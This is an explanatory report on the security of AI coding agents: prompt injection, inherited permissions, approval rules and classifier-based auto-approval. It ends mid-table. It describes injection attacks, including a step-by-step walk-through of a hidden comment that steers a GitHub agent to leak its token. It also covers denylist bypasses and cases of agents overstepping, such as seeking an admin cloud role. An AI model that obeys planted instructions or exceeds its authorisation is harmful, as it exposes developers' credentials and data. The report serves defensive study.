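# The attack surface of AI coding agents: delegated permissions, remote execution and scheduled tasks

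## What is a coding agent, and what can an attacker gain from one?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly calling tools to read files, edit them and run commands. A developer might ask it to fix a failing test, and the agent then finds the cause, changes the code and checks the result. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Each wraps a model in a harness, the program that supplies the tools, checks permissions and executes the model's actions.

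*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses and finds the same seven subsystems in all of them. One subsystem decides which actions run, which need approval first and which are forbidden. Its size varies widely, from a cap on cost and the number of steps in a research harness of about 100 lines to a combination of policy rules, a model that reviews approvals and operating-system limits on three platforms in Codex.

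A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can influence it or extract something from it. Coding agents have a large attack surface because they read text that strangers wrote and act with a developer's permissions.

### The agent loop

A session begins when the harness sends the model a prompt. The prompt contains the user's request, the harness's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command, but at this point the request is only text.

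The harness then checks the request against its permission mode, the setting that determines whether an action runs freely, needs approval or is refused. Approval can come from a person, a stored rule or a second model. An approved command runs as an ordinary program on the machine. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which proposes the next step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a very similar one for Claude Code.

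In Anthropic's example, a user asks for the failing tests for a login module to be fixed. In the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again. They pass, so in the fourth turn it writes a closing message without a tool call, which ends the loop. Larger jobs chain dozens of tool calls. If the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as a tool result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

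Outsiders can influence an agent through the output returned to it. A downloaded file, web page or bug report enters the conversation the same way as a test result and can then affect what the model proposes. The check before execution may also have gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. MCP servers, add-on programs that give an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, must enforce their own limits.

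### What a session can reach

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a session has access to "any command you could run". On a typical developer's machine that puts the following within reach:

- Source code, including unpublished work. In auto mode, now the starting mode for interactive sessions, Claude Code reads files outside the project folder without asking, as Anthropic explains in its security documentation.
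- SSH keys, the files that log a developer in to servers and code hosts. Whoever copies one can log in as the developer until someone revokes it.
- Cloud and repository tokens, which often sit in configuration files or environment variables. A stolen cloud token can expose customer data or run up bills. A repository token may allow changes to the code.
- The build system, meaning the scripts and package managers that turn source code into a product. An attacker who alters a build can reach everyone who installs the result.
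- The network, both as a way into internal systems and as a way to send data out.

None of this requires a software flaw. An operating system grants permissions to user accounts, and the agent's commands run under the developer's account, so they have the same permissions as commands the developer types. Inherited authority means the files, credentials and network access an agent can use because it runs as the developer. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* includes inherited authority in its definition of such agents, which act with the access and permissions of the signed-in user.

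Agents also run outside a developer's laptop, for example in GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs (workflows) for code projects hosted on GitHub. An agent there may inherit the job's files, token permissions and outside credentials (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*). By default, everything in such a job shares one zone of trust. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) acknowledges that a rogue agent there can access authentication secrets and contact arbitrary hosts.

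### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a person addresses the model directly to make it break its own rules. A user can fall victim to prompt injection while making an ordinary request.

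The fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. Programmers can pass user input to a database in a form that the database will never interpret as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models offer no such separation between data and instructions. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Developers can train it to give more weight to its instructions, or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate the two. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix.

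The underlying problem, called the confused deputy, was known long before language models. Someone who lacks permission to do something tricks a program that has permission into doing it for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file asked the compiler to save its debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

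Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. The remedy was a "capability", a reference that names a file and carries the permission to use it, so that a user could pass on only the access they already had. David C considers language models worse off than the compiler because they are "inherently confusable" deputies, which nobody can rewrite to track whose request they are serving. Designers can instead limit the damage, and David C cites one rule of thumb for doing so: while a model handles text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

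More recent results suggest that current models are at least much harder to fool. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios on versions of Claude Code publicly available as of July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. In later posts tagged *lethal-trifecta*, Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such mode could catch a harmful software package hidden behind normal-looking setup instructions. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and an attacker who can post for free can try thousands of times.

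### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for when prompt injection can lead to data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and some way to send data out. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which in 2025 combined all three. It could read private repositories and public issues (bug reports and requests, which a stranger may have written). It could also create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

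A coding agent on a developer's machine often meets all three conditions as soon as it starts. It inherits the developer's access to private data, and its ordinary work involves reading untrusted text and using the network. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest to remove, and praised OpenAI for restricting outgoing network requests in ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode in June 2026. The mode does not keep injected text out of the conversation, so an attacker can still distort the answers.

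Theft is not attackers' only goal, though. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at agents and found 43 attacks. Nakibly and Babo both work at Radware, which sells security products. Nineteen of the attacks were meant to steal secrets. Of the other 24, 16 were meant to make the agent work for the attacker, for instance by endorsing the attacker's projects, and eight were meant to forge an agent's verdict. An agent that takes in untrusted input and has permission to change things can do a good deal of harm.

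### Three meanings of "remote"

Discussions of coding agents use the word "remote" for one kind of attack and two kinds of product.

| Term | Meaning | Where the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution (RCE) | An attack outcome: an outsider's code runs on the victim's machine | On the victim's machine |
| Remote control | A product feature: a person steers an agent session on one machine from another device | On the machine that hosts the session |
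| Cloud-run agent | A product: the agent works on a machine its vendor operates, with access to the user's repository | On the vendor's machine |

What a hijacked agent can reach depends on whether it runs on the developer's own computer or in the vendor's cloud. With Claude Code's Remote Control, a phone or browser connects to a process on the developer's computer. Anthropic states that no cloud machine or sandbox is involved, so the session keeps all the authority it inherited from that computer. A session in Anthropic's cloud runs in an isolated virtual machine with limited network access. It holds a stand-in credential, which a proxy outside the machine exchanges for the real GitHub token, and it can push changes only to the current branch. An attacker who took over that session could damage the work in the repository but could not reach the SSH keys on the developer's laptop.

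RCE can follow from hijacking either kind of session, or from a flaw with no agent in it at all.

### One attack, step by step

Suppose a GitHub project runs an agent that sorts incoming issues and comments, and the agent's job has a token that allows it to change the repository. Anyone with a GitHub account can post a comment that the agent will read.

1. A stranger posts what looks like an ordinary remark about a bug. It contains an HTML comment, a passage that GitHub never displays but that the agent receives in full, with instructions for the agent. The project can break the chain here by stripping hidden text that outsiders wrote. Instructions in plain sight would still get through.
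2. The new comment starts the agent. *GitInject* (2026), a study of such attacks on automated pipelines, recommends letting only members and owners trigger it. Many projects would have to build that check themselves: Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 ready-made AI components for GitHub Actions and found explicit controls on who may call them in only 21. An agent whose whole purpose is to sort strangers' reports cannot use this fix and depends on the later ones.
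3. The harness places the stranger's text beside the project's own instructions, and the model follows it. A more resistant model would break the chain.
4. The model proposes a command that reads the token, and the harness runs it. A person or a rule could refuse the command, or the project could give the agent no command line. It could also keep the token out of reach. GitHub's standard step for fetching code saves the token in a file that the agent can read, and *GitInject* names a one-line setting that prevents this.
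5. The token leaves, either in a web request or inside a public reply. Egress control, meaning limits on where a program may send data, blocks the web request. The reply is harder to stop because replying is part of the agent's job. In its newer Agentic Workflows, GitHub gives the agent no secrets and read-only tools, and a separate job screens and applies the changes the agent has declared.
6. The stranger uses the token. If it only permits reading public issues, there is little to gain.

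A real case from July 2026 came close to this. Nakibly and Babo found an issue with hidden text in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent. The text was addressed to the project's duplicate-finding agent, correctly named its command tool and included instructions to copy the job's token to where a later step could leak it. Their census covers only what attackers posted, so it doesn't show whether any of the attacks worked. None of the 43 attacks was in a comment, but the sample included few comments. However, researchers showed in April 2026 that comments could make Google's Gemini agent for GitHub Actions reveal a full API key, according to SecurityWeek.

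Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five current models with simulated tools. Four never complied. The fifth, a small and fast OpenAI model, carried out eight (19%), but none when the hidden text was removed. Each model gave a single response to a simplified prompt, so the figure is a poor guide to success rates in live projects. The small model's result is still the most relevant, because small, fast models are the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. Resisting an attack could also mean failing the legitimate task, as when Anthropic's largest model in the test returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs.

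Opportunities for this kind of attack are far more common than attempts. Wang and colleagues, mostly academics, with some from the security company 360, analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI components and confirmed 496 exploitable cases under their own threat model. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in about one of every 3.3 million items they scanned.

### Why execution security differs from model behaviour

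Step 3 of the example depends on how the model behaves, while steps 4 to 6 depend on what the surrounding system permits, which is the subject of execution security. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) argues for treating model behavior and execution security separately. Even a perfectly aligned model can carry out a dangerous action if nothing constrains it, and a system that blocks the action whatever the motive will also stop a hijacked model from carrying it out.

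NVIDIA researchers demonstrated the first half of that argument in August 2025. They opened a pull request that added a harmless-looking package to a project's list of dependencies. When Cursor's agent was asked to review open pull requests, it installed the dependencies to test the change, as a careful human reviewer might, and the package ran the researchers' code on the machine. The agent had earlier detected and refused a more obvious version of the attack, but this time the harmful code was inside a package that the task gave it a reason to install.

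Some flaws in coding agents can be exploited without any mistake by the model. One, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-59536 and given a CVSS severity score of 8.8 out of 10, affected older versions of Claude Code, which could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic has fixed it. The hacking contest Pwn2Own made the same distinction in its 2026 rules for coding agents. Entrants had to cross a security boundary through ordinary use, and merely getting a model to produce bad output did not count. Contestants broke into both Codex and Cursor under those rules.

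Rashidi's second claim is that a hijacked model is harmless if the system refuses what it attempts. This holds for commands and credentials, but it is weaker for output the agent is allowed to produce. Wang and colleagues describe workflows in which a later script acts on what the agent writes, such as a label or a verdict. An attacker who controls the verdict doesn't need the agent to run a forbidden command. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, the small OpenAI model followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict, but only four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. They advise that a model's verdict should never open a security gate on its own.

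## What does a developer hand over when approving an agent's actions?

A developer who approves a command may permit only that action, or every later command that matches a pattern, in the current session and all future ones. The scope depends on which option the developer selects and how the harness stores the choice. Approval is often the last check before a command runs with the developer's permissions.

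### How harnesses store and match permissions

Terminal harnesses generally sort commands with three lists, as Chen and Lin explain in *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026). A deny rule blocks every command that matches it, whatever the other lists contain. An allow rule lets matching commands run without asking again. Any other command goes to an evaluator, which is usually the user but in some newer designs is a second model called an approval classifier. Some harnesses also let users write ask rules, which force a prompt for chosen commands.

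Claude Code stores its rules as short lines of text in settings files. The rule `Bash(npm run test *)` covers shell commands that start with `npm run test`, which usually runs a JavaScript project's tests. A rule without the asterisk covers one exact command. A team can share rules through one file in its repository, while a second file holds each developer's own rules for the project. When a developer answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code writes an allow rule to the personal file and applies it in later sessions too. The saved rule is sometimes a pattern and sometimes the exact command, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

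The permission mode controls what happens when no rule determines whether a command may run. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer. In auto mode, a classifier decides, and in bypass mode, the command runs. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on paid individual and team plans since 14 August 2026, as Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Administrators can fix a mode for their whole organisation.

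OpenAI's Codex CLI also has policy rules and a model reviewer, but it relies more on the operating system. The user picks one of three sandbox tiers, which permit reading only, writing within the project, or full access. In *Approval Laundering*, Yang Wang (2026) tried to observe individual approvals in `codex exec`, the version of Codex meant for scripts. Wang set up a hook, a command that the harness should run automatically before each action. Codex accepted the configuration but never ran the hook. Wang concluded that once the user has chosen a tier for such a run, every action within that tier goes ahead without a separate check. Wang tested version 0.154.0 and couldn't reach OpenAI's documentation to rule out a configuration mistake.

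An allow rule in Claude Code approves commands by their text, while a sandbox tier in Codex limits what a command can do once it runs, whatever its text.

In practice, a permission granted to a main Claude Code session also covers its subagents. A subagent is a second model session, with its own instructions, to which the main session can delegate part of a job. Claude Code labels each call with the identity of the subagent that made it, but Wang found that it doesn't use the label when looking for a matching permission rule.

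### Approval fatigue

Developers approve 97% of the permission prompts Claude Code shows them, according to usage data Anthropic published in August 2026. They reject 39% of plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude Code submits for approval. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face dozens or hundreds of prompts stop reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show that developers are inattentive. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the proposed design. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a plainly dangerous command, which is more direct evidence of inattention. Anthropic paid for that experiment too, and it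 published all these figures to justify replacing prompts with its own classifier.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand in their settings files to allow shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice to allowing any command. Together these groups account for 48 of the 49.5 points, so nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule by hand wrote one with almost no limit.

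Many developers skip the rules altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These numbers predate the switch to auto mode, so the share of sessions in bypass mode may have fallen since.

The tools encourage broad approvals. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that developers often have to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and answering constant prompts. Someone who wants to leave an agent working for an hour can't do so if it stops every two minutes, and a broad rule is the quickest way to stop the prompts.

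### Why allowing any Python command allows everything

The Python interpreter is a program that runs other programs. The rule `Bash(python:*)` matches any command that starts with the word "python", so a developer who approves it allows the agent to run any Python program, though they may have had only one test script in mind. A few lines of Python can read SSH keys, delete a folder or send data to a server. They can also start other programs, including ones that would otherwise have needed the developer's approval.

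Deny rules do little to narrow such a permission, because they also work by matching text. A rule that forbids the usual command for deleting files doesn't match a Python program that deletes them. The agent is then limited only by the permissions of the developer's user account and by the sandbox, if there is one.

Commands that run a project's own scripts raise the same problem. A rule that allows `npm run` permits any script the project's configuration file defines, and an agent that can edit this file can define new ones.

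Auto mode therefore suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and the classifier judges each command instead. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the developer switches to another mode. Chen and Lin ran experiments to identify which commands have their allow rules suspended. They found that the list omitted a common text-processing tool that can also run arbitrary code, and reported the gap to Anthropic.

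### How an approved command can do more than the developer approved

Narrower rules help, but even an exact rule leaves a gap. Wang, a postdoctoral researcher at Fudan University, tested whether Claude Code's actions stay within the approvals that permit them. The tasks were harmless, and nobody attacked the agent or gave it anything designed to mislead it.

Wang distinguishes a grant from a call. A grant is the developer's approval, which specifies a person, an agent, a session, a tool and a scope, such as the pattern `npm run test *`. A call is what the agent later asks the harness to run, with its own agent, session, tool and arguments. The distinction is necessary because a developer approves a pattern before any particular command exists, so there is no approved command to compare with the executed one.

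An approval fails in Wang's sense if the harness runs a call without asking again, even though the call doesn't fit the grant or has effects the grant doesn't permit. A call might not fit because a different agent made it, for example. Wang writes the second condition as E(c, σ) ⊈ Perm_G(c), where E(c, σ) is the set of effects of call c on a machine in state σ, and Perm_G(c) is the set of effects that grant G permits for that call. The state includes the machine's installed hooks and scripts, so the same approved command can have different effects on two machines.

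Wang calls these failures "approval laundering" and sorts them into six classes. Each scenario had 19 or 20 valid runs, all on Claude Code with one model. The tool class had two scenarios.

| Class | How the action went beyond the approval | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command started another program, which read a file that the rule never mentioned | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
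| Argument | A Git hook added a file to an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 26–66% |
| Temporal | A rule meant to stand for an earlier session's approval applied in a new one | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Tool (different tool) | The agent tried to reach the network through the shell, with permission only for a web-fetching tool | 0 of 19 | 0–17% |
| Tool (same name) | An approved command name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
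| Delegation | A subagent used a permission given to the main session | 18 of 19 | 75–99% |
| Semantic | The description meant for the approval prompt left out the file that the command touched | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

Wang's example of the argument class uses Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Git saves changes in commits, and a commit normally includes only the changes that someone has "staged", or marked for inclusion. The test project contained a source file and a file of scratch notes with a recent edit that nobody had staged. The settings allowed one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`. The project also had a Git hook that staged every changed file just before each commit, which Wang describes as a common convention.

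The edited notes ended up in the commit in nine of the 20 runs. In eight of those, the agent ran the approved command exactly as written, and in the ninth it added a harmless status check. In ten other runs, it attempted a narrower commit, such as one that named only the source file, and Claude Code blocked it because the text didn't match the rule. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to commit. Claude Code's matching worked as designed each time, even though it blocked the more careful command and allowed the one that included the notes.

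A classifier would probably not have caught this. Wang points out that committing code is neither dangerous nor unexpected during such a task, and that a check on the command does not examine the hook. The harm depends on what the notes contain, since a commit stays on the developer's machine until someone publishes it.

These rates may not carry over to ordinary use, because Wang built the environments to contain the gaps, planting the hook in one scenario and the misleading program name in another. The 45% describes only how this model behaved in this project. The commit failure can't occur in a project without such a hook, and nobody has measured how many projects have one.

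Wang decided what each grant permits without asking any developers what they thought they were approving. The temporal class result depends entirely on that decision. People click "don't ask again" so that the rule will outlast the session, and 20 out of 20 shows the feature working as intended. Wang also wrote the rule into the settings in advance rather than carrying a real approval from one session to the next. The delegation result is more useful, because a developer who approves a script for the main session may not expect a subagent to run it.

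The runs were also not fully independent. Every session loaded extra plugins and a summary of an earlier session, so the true uncertainty may be greater than the intervals indicate. The study is a single-author working draft, and Wang could see the automatic scorer's verdicts while checking samples of them. Wang did find an error this way, and correcting it raised the scope result from 16 to 20. These limitations don't undermine the narrower conclusion that a rule about a command's text doesn't limit its effects, because a single clear run is enough to show that.

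### Why a signed approval stops some failures and not others

Wang proposes to fix this with a signed token for each approval. When a developer grants a permission, a separate program computes a keyed hash, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. The hash covers the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. Before each later call, the program recomputes the hash from the details of that call and refuses the call unless it finds a matching token that hasn't expired.

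Wang replayed 118 recorded runs through this check. Delegation failures fell from 18 to zero and temporal failures from 20 to zero, and the token also stopped both kinds in six live runs. Scope failures stayed at 20 out of 20. Git failures fell only from nine to eight. The one the token prevented was in a run where the agent had added a status check, so the command no longer matched the approved text exactly.

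A subagent's call carries a different identity from the one in the grant, so the codes don't match. In a scope failure they do match, because the developer approved `npm run test` and the same agent ran it in the same session with the same tool. The token covers only that request, and the unexpected access happened after the request had passed, when npm started another program that read another file.

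Matching the command text more closely wouldn't help, because the text never changed. A warning about later changes to the project wouldn't help either, because the hook and the script were in place before the approval. Wang suggests analysing a project's existing hooks and scripts before granting a permission, but has not tested the idea. A sandbox instead limits what a command and everything it starts can reach.

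The token has limitations. None of the six live sessions finished its task after the refusal, and Wang didn't test whether the token can allow legitimate delegation while blocking the rest. The prototype also kept its secret key in a file that the agent's user account could read, so an agent that found the key could approve its own actions.

### Why deny rules miss so much

If allow rules permit too much, developers can add a denylist of commands that an agent must never run. Chen and Lin, both at Ohio State University, tested 1,709 command denylists from GitHub projects and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, meaning that they couldn't fully block the operations they were meant to block.

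One project in the study wanted to keep its agent from displaying files that typically hold passwords and other settings. Its denylist named six common commands for displaying a file, but many other standard commands can do the same thing, including some meant mainly for copying or comparing files. A deny rule matches the way a command is written, so whoever writes a denylist has to think of every way to write a command with the same effect.

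A command that the denylist misses must still match an allow rule or get the evaluator's approval before it runs. Chen and Lin consider this second check weak when the evaluator is a person, citing an earlier finding that users accept 93% of requests. In a session with a broad allow rule or in bypass mode, there may be no second check.

Chen and Lin assume an attacker who controls the commands the agent proposes and has read the denylist, which is realistic for a list in a public repository. A fragile list can still help prevent accidents, since it blocks the most obvious form of a mistake. But an agent that tries another approach after a refusal may find a gap in the list without an attacker's help.

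### Saved approvals that exposed passwords

Stored approvals can contain secrets such as passwords. For example, an agent may propose a command that queries a database and includes the password. If the developer chooses "don't ask again" and Claude Code saves the exact command, the personal settings file will contain the password in plain text. Publishing the project with that file would then expose the password.

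The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for such files in early November 2026. Press reports give several different totals for what it found, mostly because they count different things.

| Where Apiiro looked | Extent | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the personal settings file | 1,122 of 104,185 copies | 1,379 |
| Older versions in Git's history, for secrets missing from all current copies | 509 repositories | 734 |
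| Shared settings files, agent transcripts and other places | Includes 298 shared settings files | 426 |
| Total | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

The 426 is the total minus the first two rows. The Hacker News put the 1,122 files in its headline, while KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), a German report, led with the 2,539 secrets. Both figures are correct. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mistakes the number of files for the number of secrets. It describes "1,122 secrets" and another 1,160 elsewhere, which would make only 2,282. The files contain 1,379 secrets, and adding the 1,160 found elsewhere gives 2,539.

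Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree. Apiiro didn't test the secrets, so the number that worked is unknown, though one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro sells security products and has an interest in a large total. Even so, the 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords and 43 logins for public servers, and a single working one can be enough for a serious breach.

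To keep the personal file private, Claude Code adds its name to that computer's list of files for Git to ignore when it first writes the file in a Git repository. The list isn't copied with the project, so a copy on another computer lacks the protection. If someone has already committed the file, Git also keeps tracking it, and new approvals go into the published file without a warning. Half of the affected repositories had contained the exposed file for at least 217 days.

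Who committed these files is in dispute. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that people had checked in the public copies by hand. Apiiro found that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file. Claude therefore took part in many of the commits, though a developer may have asked it to commit everything. KIberblick adds that Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model about two other files that often hold passwords but don't mention its own settings file.

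Of the 16 coding agents that Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full approved command to a project file by default. The problem was already known by April, when TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reported that the security company Lakera had searched about 46,500 packages on npm's public registry and found the same settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of the files, in 30 packages, contained live credentials. Cherny said in November that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved commands and that the team was considering a basic scan for them, but he gave no date.

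Existing scanners are a poor substitute. Apiiro ran two widely used ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files, and both missed 215 of them. They look mainly for known key formats, so they can miss a password typed into a command, which can look like any other word.

Developers who find a password in such a file should change the password first, because deleting the file leaves copies in Git's history and in other people's copies of the repository. To prevent another leak, KIberblick recommends approving patterns such as `npm run:*` instead of exact commands, since a pattern contains no password. But auto mode doesn't let `npm run` through unchecked, because it can run arbitrary code. KIberblick also recommends a safer option, which is to keep the password in an environment variable, a named value stored outside the command. The saved rule then contains only the variable's name and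 can stay as narrow as the original command.

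## Can a second model approve actions more safely than a person?

Several coding agents now let a second model answer the permission prompts that developers tend to click through. The best documented examples are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. In Anthropic's tests, its approval classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did. University researchers have since found that such classifiers often approve actions that overstep a limit the user never stated, and that they miss harm in code they can't read.

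### How auto mode decides

Each action in auto mode passes through a fixed sequence of checks, and the first one that applies settles the matter. Anthropic gives the current order:

1. The developer's own deny, ask and allow rules come first, apart from the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends.
2. Actions that only read go ahead, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later through version control. Claude Code asks once before its first read outside that folder, and writes to certain protected files still need a check.
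3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the classifier works in two stages. The first stage is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word verdict. Actions it allows run immediately, while any it flags go to the second stage, which receives the same text but reasons before deciding.

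The classifier receives only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent can't argue for its action, and the tool results, because they could contain planted instructions. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords to a stranger and the agent tries to, the classifier never receives the page but can still detect that the user didn't ask for this. However, without the tool results, it can't check where a detail came from. When the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't determine whether a lookup returned that number or the agent made it up.

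The agent itself does read tool results. A separate probe on Anthropic's servers scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The probe makes an injection less likely to work but doesn't rule it out, because the suspicious text stays in the conversation.

Subagents need extra checks because, inside a subagent, the main session's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the subagent does looks authorised. The classifier reviews the delegated task before the subagent starts and the full record of its work when it finishes. If the second review finds a problem, the main session still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top. Between the two reviews, the subagent's actions go through the same three steps as the main session's, with the same allow rules. The gap Wang found, in which a subagent uses a permission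 given to the main session, would therefore remain for narrow rules.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary approval prompts return. Runs with no person present can't fall back on prompts. In March, Claude Code ended these runs when they reached either limit, but now the agent keeps working without the blocked action.

One purpose of the classifier is to block overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. In a case reported by Anthropic, one of its employees asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to obtain a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the role exceeded the request.

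### How Auto-review differs

With Auto-review, a Codex agent can do anything its sandbox permits without a review. For anything else, such as opening a network connection or writing outside the permitted folders, it files a request, and a separate Codex agent approves or rejects it in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions.

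| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Actions that the rules and the exemptions for reads and project edits don't settle | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What it receives | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| What it doesn't receive | The agent's prose and reasoning, tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
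| After repeated refusals | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

OpenAI's reviewer can look up what a command would affect and may run read-only checks, but hostile text in a tool result can reach it. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages and tool results from its classifier. When it tried including them, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions.

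*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use of auto-review. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

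OpenAI used artificial cases to test whether the reviewer refuses dangerous actions, because its real traffic contains few of them. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions that followed from prompt injection and involved running an outsider's code, revealing secrets or uploading data. That second rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to refuse. People and automated tools also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI was still working on fixes in April.

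### What the March error rates can support

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before its release in March. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number", and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine actions, which is too few to fix the rate with any precision. The limits of a 95% interval are the true rates p for which the observed 17.3% lies exactly 1.96 standard errors away:

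|0.173 − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/52)

The two solutions are about 0.094 and 0.297, so the classifier could miss about one overeager action in eleven or about three in ten.

The interval doesn't account for the uncertainty from how Anthropic collected the 52 actions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed aren't in the sample, and the classifier may do better or worse on those. The test also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the default is now Sonnet 5.

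The second stage accounts for many of the misses. On its own, the first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. In a session with 200 harmless actions to review, that would mean 17 wrongful blocks, close to the limit at which permission prompts return. The full classifier would make about one. Anthropic accepted more misses so that the agent could keep working.

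In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force push, which overwrites the history on the server, but the classifier sometimes treated the request as approval for one. Anthropic's rules now require the user's approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch, so "you can force-push" no longer clears a block.

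### People against the classifier

Whether a miss rate of this size is acceptable depends on how well people do the same job. The most direct evidence is the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which Anthropic published in August 2026, a week before auto mode became the default. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and no dangerous command ran.

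The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
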